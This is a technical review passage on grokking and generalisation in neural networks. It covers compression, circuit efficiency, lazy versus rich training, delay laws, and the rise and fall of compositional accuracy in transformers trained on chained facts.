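Description length is still useful if it includes the cost of a rule's mistakes. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare possible solutions by their total cost in bits:

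total cost = *L* + *N* × *D*

*L* is the length of the rule's description, *N* is the number of training examples, and *D* is the average number of extra bits needed per example because the rule predicts imperfectly. With little data, a short and inaccurate shortcut has the lower total. The correct rule becomes cheaper when

*N* > (*L*_rule − *L*_shortcut) / (*D*_shortcut − *D*_rule)

For example, if the correct rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.1 bits per example, it becomes the better choice above 10,000 examples. If both rules fit the data equally well, the shorter one remains preferable however much data there is.

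Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, where colour was a shortcut and shape was the reliable cue. They report that networks switched between cues in the same sequence as the best compression method. However, this theory predicts which solution a network learns from a given amount of data, not the order in which solutions appear within a single training run.

Their measure of length also depends on the learner. They estimate it by prequential coding, which adds up how badly a network predicts each new batch of data before training on it. Parity can then count as complex despite its short definition. This makes the explanation partly circular, because the measure already includes how hard the rule is for the network to learn.

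### Simple or just frequent?

Biderman and colleagues suggest that networks may instead learn whatever patterns occur unusually often, with no special preference for simple statistics or slowly varying functions. Nature, or the way people collect data, could make those patterns the ones that simple statistics describe well. Networks would then learn in the same order. Biderman and colleagues propose this as a way to unify the two biases, but they don't test it.

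In text, the two explanations are hard to separate because a word is always at least as frequent as any pair of words that contains it. The order in which the Pythia models learned single tokens and pairs therefore fits both. Frequency alone can also produce an order, as in the domino effect, where a network learned the more common of two similar parity tasks first. In a deep linear network, frequency is part of the strength *s*, since more examples of a pattern strengthen its overall correlation.

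But frequency in the ordinary sense can't explain every case. In the addition experiments, every training example included both the thousands digit and the units digit, yet the networks learned the thousands digit first. Paren's feed-forward networks also did worse on longer parities when the number of examples stayed the same. If the correlation between the leading digits and the thousands digit counts as a frequent pattern because it appears across many sums, then the frequency explanation hardly differs from the explanation by strength.

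A clear test on natural images and text would need training data in which simple patterns are rare and complex ones are common. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, notes that controlled changes to the training data would provide the strongest evidence, but researchers seldom make them at realistic scale because of the cost.

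## Why does training replace a shortcut that already fits the data?

Modular addition is the best-understood case in which a network abandons a memorised table, because researchers have worked out what the network computes afterwards.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 113. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 epochs, when it rose to nearly 100%.

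### How the network adds

The trained network adds angles, as on a clock, in three steps:

1. For a frequency *k*, it turns the number *a* into the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network represents this angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It adds the two angles, using the identity cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*) and a similar one for the sine.
3. It gives every possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The score is highest when *c* is the correct answer. Adding 113 to a number only adds full turns to its angle, so the wrap-around needs no extra step.

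With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. For *k* = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely combined five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the one that is 8 too high scores about 1.4.

To check this explanation, the researchers removed frequencies from the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies clearly raised the loss, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%.

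Other networks may learn other frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the frequencies that emerge in two-layer networks to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which lucky starting weights give some components a head start.

### Progress behind a flat accuracy curve

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training. They measured the restricted loss by keeping only the five frequencies in the output, and the excluded loss by removing those frequencies and computing the error on the training data. A memorised table spreads over all frequencies, so losing five of them hardly affects it. The excluded loss therefore rises as the network comes to rely on the trigonometric algorithm.

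Training went through three phases:

- **Memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400).** The network fits the training data without using the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400).** Training loss and test loss stay flat, but the excluded loss rises and the restricted loss begins to fall.
- **Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000).** The weights shrink sharply, the remains of the table disappear, and test accuracy jumps.

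The jump therefore comes when the network discards the table, well after the new algorithm has formed. In the grammar networks, too, a subnetwork followed the hierarchical rule before the full network did. But Nanda and colleagues' two measures depend on which frequencies the finished network uses, so they could calculate them only after training and could not use them to predict when the jump would come.

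The sum of the squared weights fell during circuit formation and fell faster during cleanup, which suggested that weight decay was responsible. The delay was longer with less weight decay, and these networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation.

### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, turned this idea into a theory with testable predictions. The network minimises

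total loss = error on the answers + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights)

where α sets the strength of weight decay. The usual error measure for classification, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the correct answer's score pulls further ahead of the others, even when every answer is already right. Higher scores generally need larger weights, and weight decay penalises those. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same scores with smaller weights. When two circuits both fit the training data, gradient descent can lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

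Grokking then requires a generalising circuit that is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. In a simulation, Varma and colleagues gave a model two ready-made tables, one correct everywhere and the other correct only on the training data. Each table's strength was the product of two adjustable numbers, so a table that started near zero strength grew slowly, like the patterns in Saxe's deep linear networks. Generalisation was delayed when the generalising table was more efficient but slower to learn. There was no delay when both tables learned at the same speed, and test loss never fell when the generalising table was less efficient.

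The theory also explains why the amount of data matters. A memorising circuit has to store every new training example, so it becomes less efficient as the data set grows, while a generalising circuit already gets new examples right and doesn't need to change. The two are equally efficient at some critical data set size, and below that size memorisation is more efficient.

This led to the prediction that a network could stop generalising after it had learned to. Varma and colleagues first trained networks on all pairs for modular addition until they generalised, then continued training on only some of those pairs. When the remaining set was small enough, accuracy on the removed pairs fell to nearly zero, an effect they call "ungrokking". The change was sharp and happened at almost the same data set size whatever the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts.

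Near the critical size, the network could also end up with a mixture of the two circuits. Of 200 runs with slightly more data than the estimated threshold, at least six improved late but only partially, including one that reached 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully.

The relapse is the strongest evidence for the theory, because a network that already had the general solution lost it without being trained on any new examples. But the theory assumes that the generalising circuit is slower to learn and doesn't explain why.

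### Counting what a network has to store

Wang and colleagues used the same theory to explain why transformers learn to chain facts. They used the number of facts a circuit stores as a rough measure of the resources it needs. Their training set contains 7.2 inferred facts for each of the 38,000 chained facts, or 273,600 inferred facts in total.

A network that memorises everything stores the 273,600 inferred facts in the training set and the 40,000 atomic facts, for a total of 313,600. A network that chains facts needs all the atomic facts in its lower layers. Its upper layers need another copy of only the facts it uses in the second step. That is at most 80,000 facts, however many inferred facts the training set contains.

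| Inferred facts per chained atomic fact | Inferred facts in training | Stored when memorising | Stored when chaining, at most | Memorising compared with chaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 136,800 | 176,800 | 80,000 | 2.2 times as many |
| 7.2 | 273,600 | 313,600 | 80,000 | 3.9 times as many |
| 18 | 684,000 | 724,000 | 80,000 | 9 times as many |

This matches the shorter delays at higher ratios.

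The count also shows why a larger graph didn't shorten the delay in epochs. With five times as many entities and the same ratio, both solutions must store five times as many facts, so neither gains an advantage. In modular addition, more training pairs increase what the table must store but not what the rule must store. Circuit efficiency can therefore explain why the amount of data matters in modular addition but not in the graph task.

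If weight decay drives the change, more of it should shorten the delay. Wang and colleagues varied its strength and found that the stronger it was, the sooner grokking happened. Ali's lookup-table experiment also suggests that weight decay matters, since accuracy on unseen pairs was much higher with it than without.

The count is only a rough guide because it leaves out the storage needed to connect the two lookups. If connecting them took no storage, chaining would never need more than memorising, because the upper layers never have to hold more copies than there are inferred facts. Chaining should then eventually replace memorising even at very low ratios, but Abramov and colleagues had to raise the ratio before their networks grokked on real-world facts.

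At the highest ratio, 18, the network generalised before it had finished fitting the training data, so it can't have been replacing a complete table. He and colleagues chose this ratio for their own experiments partly because networks generalise so early there.

### From fixed to changing features

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose a rival explanation based on a network's features, the quantities it computes from its input before combining them into an answer. In their account, the network first fits the training data with the features it happened to start with, and only later learns better ones.

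The early stage is called lazy training. While the weights *w* stay close to their starting values *w*₀, the output for an input *x* is approximately

*f*(*w*, *x*) ≈ *f*(*w*₀, *x*) + ∇*f*(*w*₀, *x*) · (*w* − *w*₀)

The gradient ∇*f* measures how the output responds to each weight. In this approximation the gradient is fixed, and training only sets how much each response contributes. If the starting weights are large, or if the researcher multiplies the output by a large number, tiny relative changes to the weights can fit the training data, so the features stay almost the same.

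In one example, the correct answer is the square of the input's component along one hidden direction. The network's starting features are better suited to straight-line relationships than to squares, so it first fits the training data partly with a linear function, which makes its predictions on new data worse. Later its weights line up with the hidden direction, and the test error falls. For an input with *D* numbers, a network with fixed features needs on the order of *D*² examples to generalise, while one that learns its features needs roughly *D*. The delay in generalising appears when the number of training examples lies between these two.

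Kumar and colleagues could lengthen or remove the delay by changing only the scale of the output. This also worked on images of handwritten digits and on the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied.

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved that the change can be sharp. They considered a class of smooth networks with large starting weights, whose scale they also call α, and a small weight decay λ. At first, the overall size of the weights shrinks roughly as

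size at time *t* ≈ α e^(−λ*t*)

while their direction barely changes. Once the weights have shrunk enough, the network can no longer fit the data through tiny relative changes, and its features have to change. This happens around

*t* = (1/λ) ln α

With weight decay λ = 0.001 and α = 100, the switch comes at about *t* = 4,600. Either halving λ or raising α to 10,000 doubles this time.

Their experiments with modular addition are consistent with this explanation. Larger starting weights delayed the improvement, and stronger weight decay made it happen sooner, until the decay was so strong that the network could no longer fit the training data.

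### Where the two accounts disagree

The accounts overlap, though they use different terms. In Lyu and colleagues' theory, networks move after the switch towards solutions that separate the correct answer from the other answers as widely as possible for a given size of weights. Such solutions are nearly the same as those Varma and colleagues call efficient. The feature-learning account adds an explanation of why the shortcut comes first.

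The two explanations differ most clearly when there is no weight decay. Training then lacks the pressure that, according to circuit efficiency, removes the table, but the network can still learn new features. Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 by ordinary gradient descent, without weight decay. It still grokked, even though its weights grew.

That network minimised squared error, which doesn't reward ever-higher scores, so it doesn't directly test a theory about cross-entropy. But Lyu and colleagues used cross-entropy and also found that a network without weight decay eventually generalised perfectly, though less suddenly. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent also tends to favour efficient circuits, and that weight decay adds to this tendency.

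Shrinking the training set is a better test of circuit efficiency. The theory predicts that the network will go back to memorizing if the training set falls below a certain size, and Varma and colleagues found such a threshold. Kumar and colleagues argue that grokking needs an intermediate amount of data, but they don't calculate the boundary.

Neither account implies that longer training always improves generalisation. Lyu and colleagues constructed a task whose correct answer suited the network's starting features. The network's test accuracy reached 100%, then fell to nearly 50% as training continued on the same data. They call this "misgrokking". Whether the late solution generalises better depends on how well the task suits the kind of solution that training favours late.

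*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) concludes that the causal role of weight size in delayed generalisation remains unclear. The evidence supports the narrower claim that shrinking weights can drive delayed generalisation. They seem to be necessary for it in some networks but aren't in others.

### Predicting the delay

If weight decay does drive the change, it should be possible to calculate how long it takes. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derive the following rule, which holds up to a constant factor:

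delay ∝ (1/γ) ln(*V*_mem / *V*_post)

Here, *V*_mem is the sum of squared weights when the network has memorised the data, *V*_post is the same sum after grokking, and γ is the rate at which training shrinks the weights. For simple gradient descent, γ is the learning rate times the weight decay.

Because of the logarithm, the size of the gap matters less than the rate. In the experiments, *V*_mem was between 7.5 and 28.5 times *V*_post. With γ = 0.001, the formula gives about 2,000 steps for the smallest ratio and 3,350 for the largest, before the constant factor. Halving γ would double both step counts.

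In 293 runs, the delay varied with weight decay, learning rate and the ratio of the weights much as the rule predicts. The rule also predicts no delay if the memorising solution doesn't have the larger weights. It didn't have them in 15 runs on a parity task, and none of those runs showed a delay. At the moment of memorisation, the researchers could predict the remaining delay with an average error of 34.6%.

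The rule doesn't apply to all grokking. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained a two-layer network with squared error on addition modulo 97. The network reached 95% test accuracy after about 12,700 steps on average without weight decay, and after about 13,400 with a weight decay of 0.1. If the delay were inversely proportional to weight decay, it would have been far longer without any.

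### A race between memorising and generalising

The delay also depends on how soon the network memorises. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, treat memorisation and generalisation as a race. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half the table for modular division and measured how long each took to generalise. To time memorisation separately, they trained the same networks on random answers containing an equal amount of information.

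Larger networks memorised faster. What mattered was the fraction *f* of the network's storage capacity that the data would fill:

epochs to memorise ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.11*f*)

A network that needs a tenth of its capacity memorises the data in about 37 epochs. One that needs four tenths takes about 1,030.

Small networks generalised without delay, even when they could have stored the whole training set, because memorising it was too slow. As the networks grew, the time to memorise fell faster than the time to generalise. Consistent grokking began near, but not exactly at, the size where the two times were equal. The fitted formulas predicted that above a modulus of about 168, no network of any size would grok consistently. At moduli of 197 and 199, none of the tested sizes showed a delay in all ten runs.

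A difference in learning speed could explain the fact-chaining result at a ratio of 18. Storing 684,000 separate answers takes time, and the network may learn to chain facts before it has stored them all.

Memorisation and generalisation can also happen at the same time. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) trained transformers to fill in a table that scores how well two short strings of DNA letters match. Each answer also included four random bits, which the network could only memorise. With enough data, the network fit the large table before it fit the four bits. When accuracy on new tables began to improve, it roughly equalled the gap between training accuracy on the tables and training accuracy on the random bits, so the network was generalising while much of its memorisation was still unfinished.

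In that task, networks generalised in the fewest steps with an intermediate amount of data. Using a simpler task, So and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Each new cell in a row is 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1. Neither neighbour alone helps to predict the new cell, but in a small sample one of them may correlate with it by chance. When the researchers added weak correlations of this kind to the training data, the network learned the true rule sooner. Simple correlations can thus help a network learn the rule, as the thousands digit did in addition.

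### Simplification follows generalisation

Networks that grok also become simpler inside, and some researchers have proposed that this simplification causes grokking. Mehendale and Chopra tested the idea with effective rank, which measures how many independent directions a matrix of weights uses. A matrix that uses *k* directions equally has an effective rank of *k*. If it uses two directions but one accounts for 90% of the total strength, the effective rank is about 1.4.

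One-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 97 all memorised the training data within 250 steps. Test accuracy reached 95% between steps 6,500 and 21,000, and effective rank fell most steeply about 900 steps after that, whether the network had generalised early or late. In one matrix, effective rank fell by about 60% in networks that generalised, compared with 15% to 23% in those that only memorised.

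Timing alone doesn't rule out low rank as a cause of generalisation, so the researchers also limited the rank of selected matrices from the start. This should have helped if low rank were a cause, but limiting the matrix that encodes the input numbers stopped 15 of 20 runs from grokking. Limiting another matrix never made generalisation happen earlier on average, even though the limit left more directions than the final solution needed.

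To limit the rank, the researchers wrote a matrix as the product of two smaller ones, which also changes the speed of learning. They therefore compared these runs with runs where the matrix was also a product but had full rank. If they had compared them with ordinary networks, the limit would have seemed to speed up grokking.

These results are evidence against low rank as the cause in these networks, but not against circuit efficiency, which concerns the size of the weights. They are also consistent with the cleanup phase, in which training removes what the network no longer needs. Training may require spare directions to find a solution that later fits into fewer directions.

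### The order of the examples

Which solution a network finds depends on the path of training as well as on how efficient each solution is. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained networks on modular arithmetic with a modulus of 9,973, using only 0.3% of the possible pairs. Each network saw the same examples equally often, and only their order differed. With two fixed orders, the networks reached 99.5% test accuracy after 487 and 659 epochs. With a new random order in every epoch, accuracy was 0.30% after 5,000 epochs. Another order, designed to hinder learning, prevented it entirely.

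LeDoux attributes this to how each weight update affects the next. These effects can point in the same direction and add up when the order of the training data repeats, but they largely cancel out when it keeps changing. The main frequency of the learned solution matched the structure of the order, which supports this explanation.

The experiment covers one task, and a fixed order won't necessarily help elsewhere. But it shows that the delay doesn't depend only on the data and the network. Even when an efficient general solution exists, training may take thousands of epochs to find it.

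### Keeping a rule and its exceptions

Some tasks need both a rule and memorised answers. English verbs, for example, usually form the past tense with *-ed*, but a speaker has to remember that *go* becomes *went*. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) analyse when one network can both learn a rule and memorise answers.

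In their model, a fraction 1 − ε of the training answers follows a rule, and the rest are random. Each answer is one of two labels, so about half the random ones agree with the rule by chance. If ε is 10%, about 5% of the training examples contradict the rule. Nothing in the data marks these examples as exceptions. The network succeeds only if it applies the rule to new inputs and also reproduces the random training answers.

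With enough spare capacity, a network can learn the rule and also remember the exceptions. But the amount of regularisation that works best for the rule can make the network forget exceptions. Among networks with fixed features, only some designs can reach the best performance on the rule while recalling every exception. Experiments on photographs suggest that deeper networks, which learn their own features, largely avoid this trade-off.

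The mathematical analysis covers the finished solution, not the order in which the network learns the rule and the exceptions. It does show that memorisation can continue after the network replaces a shortcut. The network that chains facts still has to memorise every atomic fact, and stops storing only the answers it can derive from them.

### When the shortcut is as cheap as the rule

Circuit efficiency explains why a network stops using a memorised table, which grows with the data. A heuristic doesn't grow this way. In the grammar experiments, "move the first auxiliary" is the same short rule whether the training set contains a thousand questions or a million. If it also fits every question, more data won't make it less efficient than the hierarchical rule, so there is no critical data set size at which training must favour the hierarchical rule. Varma and colleagues note that their explanation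 relies on there being no circuits between the memorising cluster and the generalising one. A short heuristic is a circuit of this intermediate kind, so their explanation doesn't cover it.

A network may still replace the heuristic if some other part of the training data makes the true rule useful. In the grammar experiments, predicting centre-embedded sentences favoured a circuit that tracks sentence structure. Once the network has that circuit, reusing it for questions may be more efficient than keeping a separate linear rule. This account would extend circuit efficiency to heuristics, but nobody has measured the efficiency of the two rules in these networks. It would also have to explain why networks trained on the same data sometimes settle on different rules.

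The feature-learning account also doesn't explain why training replaces the heuristic with the rule. It explains how a network can acquire features that it lacked at the start, but those features could support the heuristic just as well as the rule.

Sometimes the more general solution is less efficient. Copying the 2,000 isolated facts into the upper layers of Wang's network would let it answer questions that end in one of those facts, but would add to the weights without improving any training answer.

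## How do in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy separate during training?

If two rules give the same answer to every question that the training distribution can produce, they have the same in-distribution accuracy. No ID curve can then show which rule a network is using. More generally, for any two rules *f* and *g*,

|ID accuracy of *f* − ID accuracy of *g*| ≤ P(*f* and *g* disagree on an ID question)

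If the rules disagree on one ID question in a thousand, switching from one to the other changes a network's ID accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. The rate of disagreement also limits the change in OOD accuracy, but researchers build OOD tests so that the rules often disagree. In the question-formation test, they disagree on every question.

Overall accuracy can hide failure on held-out problems. Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, trained small transformers on 196 of the 200 additions and subtractions of two single digits, leaving out 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5. A network that got every training problem right and all four held-out problems wrong scored 98% across the full set.

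In classic grokking, held-out ID accuracy lags behind training accuracy, while in structural grokking, held-out OOD accuracy lags behind held-out ID accuracy. A single run can show either delay, both or neither.

The gap also depends on how unfamiliar the OOD test is. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained image networks to name several attributes of an object, such as its shape and colour, and tested them on new combinations. In one experiment with partly wrong training labels, a standard network scored 75.2% when every test image shared at least three attributes with some training image. It scored 57.8% when the minimum was two and 38.1% when it was one.

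### Five patterns

In experiments on composition, the two accuracy curves can separate in at least five ways. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports the one in the last row.

| Pattern | Experiment | Course of training |
|---|---|---|
| ID late, OOD never | Wang and colleagues, chained facts | Training accuracy passes 99% at about step 14,000, and ID accuracy nears 100% at about step 700,000. OOD accuracy is still zero at step 2 million. |
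| ID late, OOD later | Zhang and colleagues, chained facts | The network is still memorising at step 3,000. ID accuracy rises first. Accuracy on questions whose first fact is isolated rises later and passes 80% within 3.5 million steps. |
| ID early, OOD late | He and colleagues, chained facts in a looped transformer | Training accuracy levels off at about step 100,000. OOD accuracy becomes stable after step 1 million. |
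| OOD oscillating | Qin and colleagues, question formation | ID accuracy is stable. OOD accuracy swings up and down, in some runs until training ends at step 300,000. |
| OOD rising, then falling | Zhang and Chen, chained facts | Over 120,000 steps, OOD accuracy peaks at 78% on average and ends at 49%. ID accuracy ends at 100%. |

"Never" and "later" can describe the same network, since Zhang's network also failed on the kind of OOD question that Wang used.

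He and colleagues used a high ratio of inferred to atomic facts, at which in-distribution accuracy rises early. Murty's grammar networks followed the same pattern.

The oscillations may depend partly on the size of the weight updates. In a side experiment, Zhang and Chen trained a modified looped transformer twice with a learning rate that shrank over time, and it finished with OOD accuracies of 97% and 100%. With a constant learning rate, two runs peaked at 98% and 96%, but their accuracy varied widely between measurements and ended at 43% and 13%. Four runs are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that oscillating accuracy doesn't necessarily reflect a lasting conflict between two rules.

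### Training on every token

In most experiments on chained facts, only errors in the final answer count towards the loss. Language models, however, are trained to predict every token, including many that the preceding text doesn't determine. After "Barack's wife's", for example, the next word could be *birthplace*, *employer* or any other relation that Michelle has. Zhang and Chen asked whether a network trained to predict every token learns to compose facts, and whether it keeps that ability.

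The experiment uses two separate graphs, A and B, each with 500 entities and the same 50 relations. Every entity has 10 facts, so each graph contains 5,000 atomic facts and 50,000 two-step chains. The training set contains the atomic facts of both graphs and 10,000 two-step sentences, all from graph A. The in-distribution (ID) test uses 2,000 other chains from graph A, and the out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses 2,000 chains from graph B. Both facts in an OOD question are therefore isolated, meaning that neither appears in a two-step training sentence.

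A standard transformer and two existing kinds of looped transformer never scored above 1.2% on the OOD test. Zhang and Chen therefore designed Baton, a looped transformer that carries the bridge entity from the first pass to the second in the same form as an input entity. They trained the main version with six seeds for 3,000 epochs.

OOD accuracy rose to 99% and stayed there when only the answer counted. When every token counted, it peaked between 89% and 98% in four runs and at about 50% in the other two, and the six runs ended between 14% and 86%. These peaks are averages over 250 epochs, so they aren't just lucky measurements.

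Memorisation is an obvious possible cause. Suppose Michelle has ten relations, and "Barack's wife's" appears twice in the training set, followed by a different relation each time. A network that uses only the general facts would give each of the ten relations a probability of 10%, while one that has memorised the training set would give the two it has seen 50% each. Memorising therefore lowers the loss on each of the two training sentences by ln 5, or about 1.61.

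Zhang and Chen separated this effect from others by splitting the error signal into three parts. If *q* is the network's prediction and *e* puts 100% on the token that actually comes next, then

*q* − *e* = (*q* − *p*_ref) + (*p*_ref − *p*_train) + (*p*_train − *e*)

Here, *p*_ref is the general prediction (10% for each relation) and *p*_train is the frequencies in the training set (50% for each of two). The first bracket pulls the network towards the general prediction. The middle one rewards it for memorising the frequencies, and the last is noise from individual sentences, which averages out over the training set.

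To remove a part, the researchers replaced the observed token with a set of probabilities wherever the next token was unpredictable:

| Target for unpredictable tokens | What remains of the error signal | Mean peak | Mean final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed token | everything | 78% | 49% |
| Frequencies in the training set | general prediction and memorisation | 93% | 73% |
| General prediction | general prediction only | 93% | 58% |
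| None (only the answer counts) | nothing | 99% | 99% |

Removing the noise raised the peak and delayed the decline. But removing the reward for memorisation as well brought no further improvement, so memorising the training frequencies can't be the whole cause.

The second relation in a two-step sentence, the token directly after the description of the bridge entity, has a large effect on OOD accuracy. With the general prediction as the target, leaving this token out of the loss kept OOD accuracy at about 99% in all six runs. When the researchers added it to a loss that otherwise counted only the answer, final OOD accuracy fell to 37%. In ordinary training on observed tokens, leaving it out raised the average peak to 96%, but five of the six runs still ended well below the level of answer-only training, so other tokens must contribute too.

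The loss of OOD accuracy comes from the second step. At the end of training, the network still found the correct bridge entity for at least 86% of OOD questions in 17 of 18 runs, and it recalled every atomic fact in graph B correctly. Inserting the correct bridge entity by hand raised OOD accuracy by at most 18 points. In the usual example, the network still finds Michelle and still gives her birth year when asked for it directly, but it often fails to get from Michelle to her birth year within a single question.

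Circuit efficiency does not readily explain this decline. In Varma's experiments, networks lost a general solution after the researchers shrank the training set, but here the training set stayed the same. Doubling the number of two-step sentences in the training set should make memorising less efficient, yet the average final level across four runs fell from 52% to 29% with the same seeds. Switching off weight decay at epoch 2,000 raised the final level in three of four runs and lowered it by 28 points in the other. Freezing the learning rate or changing a setting of the optimiser (the procedure that computes the weight updates) also did not stop the decline.

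Zhang and Chen do not know how predicting the second relation disrupts the second step. Training on every token is also not the only possible cause, since OOD accuracy fell from 99% to 82% on average when they encoded word positions differently, even when they trained the models only on the answer. These results come from small models and a single sentence format, so they show that this can happen in language-model training, but not that it does in large models.

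### A shortcut that comes after composition

The cause of the decline is clearer in another version of Baton, which stores the result of the first pass one position earlier. When this version processes an atomic fact, it can therefore compute the answer in the first pass, store it, and copy it in the second.

To measure the copying, Zhang and Chen overwrote the stored answer with a different entity and counted how often the network's output changed to match. It did so for 24% to 43% of the atomic facts in graph B at epoch 500, and for almost all of them by the end of training.

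Copying the stored answer works for atomic questions, but it removes the need to look up the fact in the second pass. OOD questions depend on that lookup, and for graph B only atomic facts trained it. OOD accuracy peaked at 85% and ended at 29%, even though only the answer counted towards the loss. When the researchers hid the stored answer during the second pass, final OOD accuracy was 80%.

This reverses the usual order. The network first learned a computation that worked on new combinations, then switched to a shortcut that fit the training data equally well. Because both solutions give the same answers on the training data, the ID results would not have shown the change.

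A similar rise and fall occurs with in-context learning, where a model works out a task from examples in its input. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that this depends on the number of different tasks in the training data. With few tasks, transformers memorised them immediately. With many, they often continued to generalise throughout training. With an intermediate number, they came close to the general solution early on, then began to memorise the training tasks and got worse on new ones.

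*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) attributes this to underfitting. It argues that the general solution is roughly a simplified version of the memorising one, so a network passes close to the general solution on its way to memorising the training tasks, much as a sketch of one face can resemble many faces until the artist adds the details.

This explanation is less convincing for chained facts. The facts in Zhang and Chen's graphs are random, so an incomplete table of answers for graph A wouldn't give the right answers for graph B. A network that answers more than 90% of the questions about graph B must have learned something other than that table.

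### Generalisation that survives inside a network

When test accuracy falls, the network may still contain the information it needs to answer correctly. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, tested this with image classifiers. They gave random labels to 20% to 80% of the training images, trained each network until it had memorised nearly all the labels or reached 500 epochs, and tested it on correctly labelled images. Test accuracy rose early in training, then fell as the networks memorised the wrong labels.

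The researchers also applied probes, simple classifiers that use a network's hidden states instead of its output. One of their probes finds the main direction of each class's hidden states on the training images, then assigns a new image to the class whose direction is closest. The probe uses the same partly wrong labels as the network, so it has no extra information about the correct answers.

In most of the networks, the accuracy of the best probes rose together with the network's own accuracy. After the peak, the probes' accuracy usually fell less than the network's and levelled off higher. Ketha and Ramaswamy call this hidden ability latent generalisation.

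A probe might succeed only because it computes something the network can't. To rule this out, the researchers replaced the network's final-layer weights with the directions the probe had found. Late in training, this improved test accuracy in most cases without any further training. The earlier layers had therefore kept useful information that the original final layer no longer used well.

There are two reasons for caution. The edit did not help ResNet-18, the most modern network in the study, and in some cases made it worse. Also, a different probe scored well above chance even on untrained networks, so some of what a probe detects may come from the images rather than training. When many labels were wrong, that probe scored higher on some early layers of ResNet-18 before training than the network ever did.

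The experiment also does not test composition, since the test images are of the same kind as the training images. Zhang and Chen's measurements suggest that lost composition would be harder to recover. They converted the hidden state just before the last processing stage directly into an answer. Between epochs 2,000 and 3,000, the accuracy of these early answers fell from 50% to 32%, while the network's final accuracy fell from 61% to 43%. Most of the decline was therefore already present before the last stage. A probe fitted to the hidden states might still recover more than this direct conversion did.

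### When longer training does not help

In two tests, more training time did not improve networks that failed to compose, although late improvement in some other experiments has encouraged the idea that it might.

In Camposampiero's experiments on images, accuracy was sometimes much lower on new combinations than on familiar ones. On simple black-and-white shapes, a ResNet-101 (a deep image network) scored 100% on familiar combinations of shape and size and 0% on new ones. On pictures of cars, it scored about 96% and 60%. To test whether grokking would close such gaps, the researchers trained the ResNet-101 for up to 240 times as many updates (60,000 epochs instead of 250 on the cars), using three data sets, two seeds and stronger weight decay.

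Training accuracy always reached 100%, but out-of-distribution accuracy never rose late in training to the level of a general solution. In the best case, it levelled off below 100%. In other cases, performance worsened even on familiar combinations. Camposampiero and colleagues conclude that insufficient training does not explain the failure, and that grokking is unlikely in this kind of task.

The first conclusion holds for the network they tested, but the second is too broad to draw from one architecture and two seeds. Some of the long runs also became unstable, and a run that gets worse on familiar images is weak evidence of what long, stable training would achieve.

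Barron and White tried the same with arithmetic. They compared four transformers, asking each one the four missing problems ten times. The smallest network, with only 1,460 parameters, got all 40 answers right. The other three, with between 5,260 and 10.6 million parameters, got none right after the usual 30,000 steps. Barron and White then trained the largest for 1.5 million steps, and it still scored 0 out of 40.

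They attribute this to capacity, because a network too small to store the table has to learn a rule, whereas a larger one can memorise the table and never learn the rule. One intermediate network solved a couple of the missing additions early in training but lost the ability after about 5,000 steps, so its out-of-distribution accuracy rose slightly and then fell.

But the long run is weaker evidence than its length suggests. It was a single run, and its learning rate started at a tenth of the usual value, so the weights could change much less per step. The smallest network's success was also narrow, as it scored 0% on additions with numbers up to 19. The researchers reported each network's best result during training, so the perfect score is the highest it reached during the run rather than its score at the end.

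Wang's network trained for 2 million steps without OOD success. This result is more informative than a flat accuracy curve alone because the network's circuit explains why more training on the same data would not help. Without such an explanation, readers can't tell whether a network will never improve or needs more time.

### Is a network that has grokked better?

He and colleagues compared networks that had gone through the long delay with networks that had trained for less time. Both kinds of network answered two-step questions about chained facts by first finding the bridge entity, so the extra training did not produce a better method for these questions.

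It did matter for questions that combine two isolated facts, which the network could not yet answer reliably when training accuracy levelled off.

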